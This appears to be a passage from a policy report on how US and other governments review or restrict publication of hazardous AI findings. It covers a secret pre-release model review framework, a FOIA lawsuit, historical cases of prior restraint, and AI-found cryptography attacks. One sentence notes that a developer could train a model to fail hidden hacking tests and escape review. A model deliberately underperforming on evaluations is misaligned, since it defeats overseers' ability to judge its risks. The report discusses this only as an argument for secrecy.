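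Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describes parts of the framework, based on accounts from people briefed on the meetings. The framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. It excludes models that anyone can download. During the review, the government must keep a model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log who does. Officials from several agencies take part, and no single office is in charge. The officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release.

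None of these reported terms concerns a paper or a system card. The full text might contain one that does, but only the companies and officials who have the text would know, so the term wouldn't help a researcher looking for someone to call.

### The lawsuit

On August 7, the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau. It also asked for fast handling, which an agency must grant or deny within ten days, according to the group's sworn statement to the court (Protect Democracy, 2026). It sued on September 1. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's argument that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release products, and who gets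 them first, without oversight from Congress or the public.

The group later narrowed its request to the framework, the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, the identity of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the arrangement. On October 30 the government replied that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and was withholding all of them in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that came with the reply.

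| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; internal deliberation and legal advice |
| A draft executive order, dated May 24 | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI labs naming trusted partners | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

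The government cited the draft order as its record of the legal authority. It listed nothing on the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. No title or description suggests a procedure for research papers or system cards, although a seven-page framework could cover them in a paragraph that an index wouldn't show.

The national security exemption covers properly classified information, but The Next Web reported in August that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified and the framework was not. Officials may have classified the framework afterwards, or the report may have been wrong. A court could settle the question by examining the document privately, but Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the government's grounds in the documents it reviewed in early November.

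### For and against a secret procedure

There are good reasons to keep part of the procedure secret. A developer that knew which hacking tasks the NSA used could train a model to fail them and escape review. A foreign intelligence service could learn from the same tasks which weaknesses worry the agency most. A thief could use the list of trusted partners to find out which organizations get powerful models before everyone else, and the government says it derived that list from companies' confidential customer lists. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the details companies give officials under the scheme could make federal systems a more attractive target. VandeHei, who reported the NSA's private dealings with the labs over encryption, thought those dealings looked like "smart, proactive thinking".

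De Mooy accepts that officials should classify some technical details, but she objects that they have kept the rules secret along with the tests. For decades, she notes, US export controls have included public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the methods behind them stayed classified. A company could look up whether the rules covered its product. She wants the government to publish the kinds of ability that lead to a review, a time limit for the review, the possible outcomes and a way to appeal, and to let a model go ahead if the review exceeds the limit. She also wants it to disclose how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what the results were.

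On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models, which stayed unavailable for 19 days. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and released it widely only after officials agreed in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that after these events no developer could regard the scheme as truly voluntary. The think tank, a longstanding opponent of the administration, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It worries mainly that a president could use secret rules to favor some companies and punish others without outsiders being able to tell.

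The case for secrecy is weaker for documents than for models. An adversary gains nothing from knowing which office reads drafts, how to send one safely, how long an answer takes or who hears an appeal. Authors need this information, especially those without lawyers in Washington. An agency could publish it and keep all its technical criteria classified.

### The White House accord

The administration's next initiative didn't fill the gap either. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The companies agreed to four layers of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*: internal model monitoring, a team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee.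 The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. It doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

Officials met the companies on December 3 to set deadlines. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will implement the controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and a board committee should aim to have met to review compliance. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists these commitments, which do not designate an office to receive sensitive drafts or set rules for what companies may publish.

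Such a rule could still come from two places. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which could include a common procedure for hazardous findings. The administration has also created a task force to coordinate federal AI policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose responsibilities include the NSA. Its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due within 120 days of October 4, or around the start of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A task force with that membership could name a single point of contact fairly easily.

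### Findings and authors without an office

Biology is the field where review procedures fall furthest short of the danger. The US government's rules on dangerous biological research mostly apply to research it funds, so a privately funded AI company can fall outside them. CAISI or the AI Security Institute may help a company that has an agreement with them, but both mainly test models, and their staff might want to consult a health or defense agency before advising on a method for making a pathogen. The company would then be waiting for an answer from officials it has never dealt with. The fake-video technique from the opening section still has no obvious government contact.

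A company can reduce the risk of a bad first call by describing the subject in general terms, leaving out the passage itself, and asking how to send it securely. De Mooy's questions about model review also apply to a draft: who will decide, by when, on what grounds, and what the author can do if the answer seems wrong. The author might also ask whether the agency may use the finding or pass it on. If officials won't answer, the company will at least know that before it hands anything over.

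Independent researchers have even fewer points of contact. A doctoral student who finds a dangerous method with a publicly available model has no agreement with CAISI, no security clearance and probably knows no one at the NSA. She can report a software flaw to the maintainer or a jailbreak to the model's developer. For a biological method, her university may have a biosafety committee, but its members are used to judging laboratory work and may never have read a machine learning paper.

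## What governments can legally stop, and what earlier attempts achieved

The doctoral student could also give up on finding an office and post her method online. Whether US officials could stop her would depend on the subject, who paid for the work and whether she had applied for a patent. No US law lets officials screen scientific papers in general, so they have to rely on narrower powers.

| Legal tool | What it can reach | Where it ends |
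|---|---|---|
| Restricted Data, under the Atomic Energy Act | Nuclear weapons information, including what private people work out for themselves | Any other subject |
| Patent secrecy order | An invention described in a US patent application | Anything the author doesn't try to patent |
| Export controls | Sensitive technology that someone sends abroad or shares with a foreigner | Published information and openly shared fundamental research |
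| Conditions on federal funding | Research the government pays for, and some other work at the same institutions | Companies and people who don't take the money |
| Court order against publication | In principle, any text | The First Amendment, which rules out nearly all such orders |

### What US law covers

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, on producing the nuclear material they need, and on using that material to generate energy, except what officials have declassified. This data is secret from the moment it is created, even if a private physicist or an AI model produced it. Ordinary classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a dangerous discovery in biology or mathematics that an AI company makes with its own money isn't classified.

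The government can impose a patent secrecy order only after an inventor applies for a patent. Under a 1951 law, a defense agency can require the Patent Office to keep an invention secret. An inventor who then discloses it can face two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Landau reported in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* in 1988 that the office was issuing about 350 new orders a year and receiving about 50 petitions for relief. Congress had complained that inventors had to choose between publishing without patent protection and applying for a patent at the risk of confiscation.

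A secrecy order can also come after the research is already public. In July 1986 the cryptographer Adi Shamir and two colleagues at Israel's Weizmann Institute applied for a US patent on a way to prove one's identity without revealing a password or any other secret. They spent the summer presenting the work in Israel, Europe and the United States. In January 1987 the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order at the Army's request and told the three to warn every American who had seen the research and to name every foreigner who had. American computer scientists and a *New York Times* reporter called the NSA, and the Patent Office lifted the order within two days. Defense officials said the Army's evaluators hadn't known that the inventors were foreign or that the work was public. The Patent Office reviews patent applications, so it has nothing to review when an AI company publishes a system card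 or keeps a method as a trade secret.

Export controls apply to information as well as goods, but US rules exclude published information and the results of fundamental research. Alice Gast, who co-chaired an expert panel on how these laws affect science, explained in GBH's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012) that the research exclusion applies only while researchers share their results freely, and lapses if they agree to limit access for any reason.

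Partial release can be legally riskier than full publication. A company may publish a method openly without an export license, yet need one to send it privately to a reviewer in London. Managed access programs face this problem whenever an approved applicant lives abroad and the material is export-controlled.

Officials have had more success controlling the export of products than of text. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) reports that the US government treated encryption software as a munition for decades, which kept strong encryption out of many American products at home as well as abroad. In the 1990s a grand jury spent more than a year investigating Philip Zimmermann, who wrote the email encryption program PGP. Meanwhile MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan. The government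 never challenged the book, and the grand jury dropped the case without explanation. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June 2026 likewise concerned models, not the documents describing them.

Government funders can go further by attaching conditions to a grant. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, quotes the terms of a 1980 National Science Foundation grant to the cryptographer Leonard Adleman. Adleman had to report any result that might need classification and delay publishing it for up to 60 days while officials decided. MIT found the wording incompatible with its own policy and negotiated different terms for a grant to Ronald Rivest, Adleman's former collaborator.

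The most elaborate funding conditions are in biology, and they changed in 2026. In May 2025 an executive order told officials to end federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens more harmful properties, and to replace the government's 2024 policy on dual-use research. The new policy, dated July 20, 2026, makes institutions check all their life-science research, whereas earlier rules relied mainly on lists of pathogens, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). Violators can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. Agencies had 120 days, until November, to write detailed guidance. Even some scientists who want tighter regulation worried that the policy's vague wording would confuse people about what the government will fund, according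 to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

The policy mostly governs which experiments may go ahead and has little effect on AI papers. Wain-Hobson (2026) points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that purely computational research remains acceptable unless it involves a foreign "entity of concern". The White House science office is to convene a group to follow developments where AI and biology meet. Institutions that take federal money must also monitor some of their privately funded work. Epstein (2025) noted in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that extending the 2024 version to privately funded research in general would require new regulations or a new law.

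That leaves prior restraint, a government order that forbids publication in advance. In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers by six votes to three. Two justices in the majority wanted proof that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. A virologist's opinion that one paragraph would help some beginners is far from meeting that standard. Some laws, including the Atomic Energy Act, also allow prosecution after publication, but a conviction doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

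### The hydrogen bomb article

The US government once persuaded a judge to block a technical article. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to print the activist Howard Morland's explanation of how a hydrogen bomb works, which was 3,350 words long according to Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"*. Morland had worked largely from public sources, but the Department of Energy argued that the article was still Restricted Data.

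Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked the article on March 9 and issued a preliminary injunction on March 26. He accepted that wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but feared that wrongly ruling against the government could lead to nuclear war. He also saw "no plausible reason" why the public needed the technical details to debate the subject, according to MTSU's encyclopedia of First Amendment cases. Experts disagreed about how dangerous the article was. Warren considered a further procedure to settle the question, but concluded that it would only add opinions to each side, according to his ruling, reproduced by Issues in Internet Law.

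The injunction lasted about six months. In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, giving his own account of the bomb. The government abandoned the case, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. Diffie and Landau think the government gave up because it was virtually certain to lose on appeal, although Warren had found its evidence strong enough to justify the injunction. No higher court ruled, so it remains unsettled whether the Atomic Energy Act can lawfully stop a publication.

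An injunction binds the people it names, so it is useful only if few others can produce the same text. Morland and Hansen were both amateurs, and each spent a long time on research that an AI agent can now help with. The government had also seen Morland's draft before publication, whereas officials would usually learn of a preprint when everyone else did. Warren could point to a statute that specifically restricts nuclear information. A lawyer trying to stop a paper on pathogens or encryption would have no such statute and would have to rely almost entirely on proving the harm.

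Secrecy did delay publication in *The Progressive*, and a would-be bomb maker still needed plutonium or enriched uranium. Someone who reads how to attack widely used software may need only a computer, so a delay helps only if maintainers use the time to fix the flaw.

### The NSA's voluntary review

Cryptographers and the NSA had begun a similar quarrel two years earlier. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing from his home address, warned an engineering society that papers at its coming symposium might break the arms export law. The NSA said he had acted on his own. The symposium went ahead, but professors presented some graduate students' papers so that the presenters would have their universities' backing if there was legal trouble. The following spring, George Davida of the University of Wisconsin received a secrecy order on an encryption device. The order gave no reason or end date, and there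 was no way to appeal. The Patent Office withdrew it in June 1978 after protests in the press.

In 1980 the NSA also told the NSF that publishing the likely results of Adleman's and Rivest's proposed research would seriously harm national security. The NSF funded both of them anyway.

Diffie and Landau write that the government wanted power over cryptography like the power it claimed over nuclear information, and that it hoped a panel of academics would recommend legal controls. The panel, which included the NSA's general counsel, considered compulsory review and rejected it, partly because its members, none of whom had sought a security clearance, couldn't judge how much secrecy was needed. In 1981 the panel proposed that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would return them promptly and explain any requested changes as far as it could.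 An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor publishers had to comply with the result.

| Date of the figures | Papers reviewed | What the NSA asked for |
|---|---|---|
| 1982, according to Wallerstein | About 46 | Two raised security concerns, which everyone involved resolved |
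| 1982, according to Landau | 35 | Changes or deletions in two |
| 1988, according to Landau | More than 500 | Changes in "a small number"; at least one author did not publish |
| 1989, according to the NSA | No total | Approval for about 93% |

By either 1982 count, the NSA objected to about one paper in twenty. If its 1989 approval rate also held for the first 500 papers, it did not approve about 35 of them as submitted. The agency never disclosed how many papers authors withheld, so the only firm figure is "at least one". No count would include researchers who dropped a subject to avoid trouble.

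Davida refused to endorse the plan. He argued that a voluntary system could lead to a compulsory one, and that companies needed strong encryption more than the NSA needed secrecy. The law review article *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* judged the voluntary system a failure and called for legislation. By 1988, Landau found much less tension between researchers and the NSA. Theoretical computer scientists had not seen the suppression they had feared, though some still thought that sending papers to the agency discouraged research. She observed that the NSA had its own reason to stay on good terms with researchers, because it could follow their work more easily if they sent it their papers.

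The system's weakness became public in 1989. Ralph Merkle, a scientist at Xerox, had written a paper on fast, cheap encryption, and the company showed it to officials when it sought an export license for a program. Xerox said the NSA had asked it not to publish the paper, while an NSA spokeswoman said the agency had no record of reviewing it. *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (Markoff, 1989) reported that a colleague who had received the paper from Merkle passed a copy to John Gilmore, a consultant in San Francisco, who sent it to more than 8,000 computer sites. Gilmore had made no promise to anyone and could not face criminal charges.

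Wallerstein gives several reasons why the arrangement might not suit other fields. Cryptography had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. Dangerous papers were rare, and the NSA understood cryptography because it worked with it every day. AI as a whole has none of these advantages. But a handful of companies whose unreleased models find attacks on encryption resemble the small community of 1981, and the NSA is still the agency best able to judge their results.

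The NSA also still has a conflict of interest. In the 1980s it objected to publication partly because foreign governments might adopt codes it couldn't break, or discover weaknesses in the codes they already used. A company that withholds a finding for either reason helps the NSA gather intelligence, but may leave its own customers using a broken code.

The NSA most feared a "blockbuster" paper, a radical breakthrough that would get out before anyone could react. It disliked receiving papers at the same time as journals did, because a dangerous result would already be circulating among reviewers. AI companies could avoid that by consulting the agency before they write anything for outsiders. They could also copy the 1981 appeals committee, provided some members had the clearances needed to examine the agency's evidence. None of the government offices described earlier has anything comparable.

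### Why a request can work better than an order

To get a court order, officials must find a law that allows it, present evidence to a judge and accept that reporters will notice. The suit against *The Progressive*, a small magazine, created an attention hazard by making its article famous. Officials can avoid all this by telephoning a company and asking it to drop a line of research before anyone has written a paper, and they need not explain their reasons in public. The administration made its 2026 request to pause work on encryption this way.

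A company may also withhold a paper because it wants contracts or permits from the government. Gilmore said people close to Xerox had told him the company deferred Merkle's paper to protect its business with intelligence agencies. Xerox's vice president for research denied this and called the delay a business decision. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company that expects to lose a contract over a paper may see withholding it as a business decision. An AI company that sells to the Pentagon and needs permission to offer its models abroad faces the same considerations.

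Officials sometimes warn that the government might impose restrictions if people do not restrain themselves voluntarily. Bobby Inman, who had led the NSA before becoming deputy director of the CIA, twice gave scientists this warning, according to The MacNeil-Lehrer Report (1982). In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* that officials may try to persuade people but may not use threats of government action to suppress speech. The ruling protects a company that is willing to sue, but one that prefers to stay on good terms with the government will probably comply, and the public may never hear about the request.

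Such requests are least effective with people who want nothing from the government. An independent researcher who dislikes secrecy can do what Gilmore did, and a foreign laboratory can ignore the request.

### The bird flu papers

Advisers can also recommend changes to a paper when officials have no power to impose them. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each made a form of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily from person to person. The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review both papers. Epstein notes that the board had no legal authority over the papers.

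In December 2011 the board voted unanimously that the journals should publish only redacted versions, without the details needed to repeat the experiments, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. The board expected the government to set up a secure way for legitimate scientists and health officials to read the rest. Both teams reluctantly agreed.

In February 2012 experts meeting at the World Health Organization concluded that the mix of national and international laws made the system too hard to create quickly, so redaction was not viable for these papers, according to The Poultry Site's *Consensus Reached over H5N1 Research at WHO Meeting* (2012). The agreement to limit access had also ended the export exemption for fundamental research. When the board met again in March, officials needed US and Dutch export licenses to let foreign experts read the new drafts, and the experts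 had to return their paper copies afterwards.

Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, told NPR that members learned they could not share the details with only some people. They had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. They voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

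Legal obstacles only partly explain the reversal. The researchers had revised and clarified their papers, and the board had heard new data and a classified briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains that the majority now thought the mutations did not produce a virus that was both highly lethal and airborne in ferrets. The majority also thought that the results could help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and that other countries might stop cooperating if the United States kept them secret. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's virus appeared to be as lethal as the natural strain, so his paper would "immediately and directly" help someone misuse the work. They also doubted that the benefits would come soon, because surveillance was too slow to catch a new strain before it spread.

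Export controls were the only instrument the Dutch government could find to stop Fouchier, according to UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office. The government required him to get a license before sending his paper to an American journal. Fouchier told NPR that *Science* would have a First Amendment right to publish once he formally submitted the paper, so the Dutch had to act before then. Publishing without a license could have meant up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015).

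Fouchier at one point vowed to submit the paper without a license, but then applied for one under protest. The minister granted it in April 2012, citing the freedom to publish, health and safety, and the American board's advice, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study*. Both papers had appeared by the end of June.

Fouchier's employer, Erasmus Medical Center, challenged the license requirement in court and lost in 2013. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported that the ruling would have applied to similar studies. An appeals court annulled the decision in 2015 because Erasmus had received its license and so had nothing to sue over. The courts gave no final ruling on the requirement itself or on Fouchier's claim that his work was exempt as fundamental research. Koos van der Bruggen, who had worked on Dutch biosecurity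 policy, told Arms Control Law in an interview that scientists generally assumed they still needed a license. He could not say how the rule would apply to emails or conference talks. Fouchier had announced his first results at a conference in Malta before the government intervened.

An AI company publishing a hazardous biology paper would also face laws that differ between countries. A team in Rotterdam might need permission to publish a text that its co-authors in Boston could post freely, so the strictest country's rules could delay a joint paper. But AI researchers who post preprints seldom allow the months of review that the bird flu papers received.

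In 2012 the board also asked for a secure way to give sensitive results to people who need them, but that request went unmet for years. IBBIS now provides this for the DNA screening data, which makes publishing a paper while restricting its sensitive details more practical than it was for Fouchier. Sharing those details may still legally require an export license.

### Confidentiality review and export controls in China

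China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, requires government bodies and institutions such as universities to review information for state secrets, which can include scientific and technical information, before making it public. Researchers often ask their institution to certify that a manuscript contains no secrets, and many Chinese journals ask for the certificate. It is less clear how far this duty applies to private AI companies that handle no state secrets.

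In China's secrecy review, as in the review inside an American AI company, the author's own institution does most of the reviewing. But a Chinese reviewer who clears the wrong paper may have broken the law, while an American reviewer usually hasn't, so the Chinese reviewer has a strong reason to refuse doubtful cases. The Chinese reviewer is also looking for state secrets, which overlap only partly with hazards to the public. The review could therefore clear a dangerous method for making a pathogen because it isn't a state secret, and block an embarrassing statistic that endangers no one.

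China has more specific rules for software flaws. Since September 2021, researchers have generally had to wait for a fix before publishing the details of a flaw, unless they go through the authorities. They also can't give an unpublished flaw to foreign organizations other than the product's maker. This prevents them from pressuring a slow maker by threatening to publish after a deadline, as researchers in the United States can. Makers must report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, so the government may learn of a flaw long before most users do.

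In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The controls would cover deploying a restricted model overseas, but not letting foreigners use one through a website or app. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

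The exemption protects people who repeat what is already known. It may not protect the first paper to describe a listed technology, since nothing about the technology is public until the paper appears. American rules are more generous because they exclude research results that are intended for publication. The simplified licenses suggest the ministry expects at least some new open-source releases to need permission. A Chinese lab that publishes a paper together with its model would have to find out whether the license covers both.

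## The AI cryptography discoveries of 2026

No US law gave officials a clear way to stop an AI company from publishing an attack on encryption, so when AI models began to find such attacks in 2026, the companies had to decide for themselves what to publish, with advice from cryptographers and the government. Anthropic published its findings in July and November after showing them to selected outsiders. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in cryptography in current use, but kept the methods secret.

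### July: HAWK and AES

A digital signature lets a computer confirm that a message or website comes from the right source. HAWK is a signature scheme that its designers hoped would resist quantum computers, which could break most of today's signatures if anyone builds a large enough one. In mid-2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, was considering HAWK in a competition for new signature schemes. Nobody was using it to protect real systems.

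AES encrypts much of the world's data. The sender and receiver share a secret key, and the version with a 128-bit key scrambles the data in ten rounds. Cryptographers often attack versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full version's safety margin.

On July 28, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had improved the best known attacks on HAWK and on a seven-round version of AES. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (2026), by Anthropic researchers Straznickas and Weis, describes the HAWK attack. According to The Hacker News (2026), the estimated work of recovering a key for the middle size of HAWK fell from 2^150 basic operations to 2^108. This is about four trillion times less work, but still far more than any computer can do. The AES attack became 200 to 800 times faster, but an attacker would have to choose 2^105 messages, a 32-digit number, and get the target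 to encrypt them.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June. It also gave advance copies of the research to US officials and industry partners, and asked academics to confirm the findings. HAWK's designers helped verify the attack, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026). On the day of release, Weis announced the attack on NIST's public mailing list, and within hours an outside cryptographer, Daniel Apon, replied that he had also confirmed it.

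The designers withdrew HAWK from the competition the next day, according to a timeline by the Finnish cryptographer Markku-Juhani Saarinen (*On AI & Cryptanalysis*, 2026). The withdrawal came about 17 hours after Anthropic's post, but the designers had already had weeks to check the mathematics, as the newsletter qtonicquantum points out in *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS*.

HAWK had no users to protect, but delaying publication gave people time to check whether the results were correct. A reviewer can't judge how dangerous an attack is until someone knows whether it works, and checking these results took longer than finding them. Mythos Preview spent about a week on the AES attack, and two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

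Another proposed attack on HAWK that summer shows what can happen without that step. On June 25, four researchers posted a preprint arguing that a much faster attack was possible if four plausible assumptions held. They had not yet tested the assumptions and said they were not claiming to have broken HAWK. Saarinen tried to build the attack using commercial AI models and reported on July 5 that one of the assumptions appeared to fail. If banks had been using HAWK, they would have spent those ten days wondering whether to replace it.

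Anthropic released both papers in full, along with code that demonstrates the HAWK attack, many of the prompts its researcher had used, and a record of the model's reasoning about AES. Neither attack threatened anyone, but the account of how the company found them is closer to what Bostrom calls a template hazard. Readers learn from it that about $100,000 of computing and a certain way of organizing AI agents can produce a publishable attack, and they could try the same approach on a cipher that people use. Defenders can use the approach too, and Anthropic evidently thought that benefit outweighed the risk. In its post about the attacks, the company also asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness with immediate real-world effects, and said academia, government and industry would all need to help answer that question.

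### The other AI attack on HAWK

While Anthropic was still waiting to publish, someone else posted another AI-made attack on HAWK. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* describes an anonymous preprint dated July 17, 11 days before Anthropic's release. Hengyi Luo later claimed authorship on NIST's mailing list and said that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had produced the attack with minimal human guidance. The attack was weaker than Anthropic's and used a different mathematical approach. HAWK's designers were still checking it at the end of July, and Saarinen leaves it out of his timeline.

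If that account is right, reviewers have useful evidence on whether attackers could find the same thing elsewhere, instead of having to guess as they usually do. Two groups using models from different companies found serious weaknesses in the same scheme within about two months of each other. A company that withholds an attack of this kind should therefore expect it to stay secret for months rather than decades. But HAWK was an unusually likely place to look, because NIST had publicly asked researchers in May to examine the scheme's mathematical assumptions more closely. Rediscovery may be slower for systems that attract less attention.

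### November: an attack on lattices

NIST has already chosen standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. Two of them rely on lattices, grids of points in many dimensions. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. Breaking either one would require solving a problem about the grid that becomes extremely hard as the number of dimensions grows. Both standards use structured lattices, whose repeating pattern keeps the keys small and the calculations fast but might also give attackers something to exploit. Unstructured lattices have no such pattern, but are slower to use.

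On November 30, Anthropic published four papers on lattices. The most important one describes a quantum algorithm, found by an unreleased Claude model, that solves some structured-lattice problems in "quasi-polynomial" time. The work grows much more slowly than exponentially with the size of the problem, but faster than any fixed power of that size. Such an attack can be a major theoretical advance and still be useless in practice. As an invented example, suppose the old attack takes 2^n steps on a problem of size n, and the new one takes 2 to the power of (log₂ n)³. At n = 512, the new attack would take 2^729 steps, more than the 2^512 of the old one.

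| Problem size | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2^64 steps | 2^216 steps |
| 1,024 | 2^1,024 steps | 2^1,000 steps |
| 4,096 | 2^4,096 steps | 2^1,728 steps |

The new attack is much faster than earlier ones on very large problems but far slower on the small ones that real systems use. Anthropic reported that its own algorithm was far slower at real key sizes. It had tried to extend the method into a practical threat and failed. The company still considered ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest methods available, but said the result had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. The other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices.

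### Who saw the drafts, and what they concluded

Anthropic gave the mathematical results to several cryptographers on November 16, two weeks before publication, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*. It also sent drafts to the US government. Word spread among researchers after a lattice workshop at MIT that month, as NPR reported in *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026).

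Several of the cryptographers who had seen the results belonged to the new Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). Its 21 members include Dan Boneh of Stanford, Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins, and Yael Tauman Kalai and Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT. They serve in a personal capacity, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026). The group advises people who find a break on how to disclose it, tell those affected and plan for replacing the broken system. AI developers had lacked a service like this for sensitive cryptography, although CIRG has no official status and no power over anyone.

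CIRG published its assessment on the same evening as the papers and concluded that the attack fell far short of breaking either standard. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would not come close to breaking the smallest versions, according to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie*. The attack gains its theoretical advantage as the individual blocks of a structured lattice grow. Stronger versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA use more blocks of the same size, so they don't grow in the way that helps the attack.

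The group expected others to improve the attack soon and could not rule out that improvements would eventually affect real systems. It recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because breaking the older systems would take a much smaller quantum computer than the new attack requires. It also advised users to choose the highest security level they could support, combine methods based on different mathematics, and build systems that let them replace a method quickly.

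Even if the mathematics was correct, experts were needed to work out its consequences for security. In *How to Respond Not if but When* (2026), Knodel notes that a formally verified proof doesn't establish the security consequences people attribute to it. A computer can check each step of a proof about very large lattices, but someone who knows the standards has to work out what the proof means for a bank's website.

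### How hints set off an alarm

People had been speculating for most of a week by the time CIRG published its verdict. The table draws on a timeline in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* and on press reports.

| Date | What became public |
|---|---|
| November 25 | Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, writes that AI labs are almost certainly sitting on cryptographic bombshells |
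| November 26 | *Nature* runs a story on a possible devastating breakthrough |
| November 27 | Aaronson writes that a major theoretical breakthrough is coming, but won't endanger systems in use |
| November 29, about 3:30 a.m. | Anthropic's Steve Weis posts a link to CIRG's website, which promises a statement |
| November 29 | Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, says he has been briefed and posts a hash of the main paper's title |
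| November 30, 7:10 a.m. | Someone reverses the hash and reveals the title |
| November 30, about 6 p.m. | Anthropic releases the papers |

By midday on November 29, Weis's post had more than 1.9 million views. He explained that CIRG was independent and that he had not meant to announce or hint at anything, but by then many readers had concluded that famous cryptographers would form a group only to deal with a disaster. Knodel finds this somewhat ironic, because experts created the group to give calm advice and its launch fed the panic.

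Hoskinson had not added a random string to the title before hashing it, so someone could find the title by guessing. The title showed that the attack needed a quantum computer and concerned structured lattices, but not how impractical the attack was. Before the full papers came out, the investor Nic Carter predicted from such partial information that plans for post-quantum systems would move away from lattice-based signatures. CIRG soon advised people to keep adopting the standards that use these signatures.

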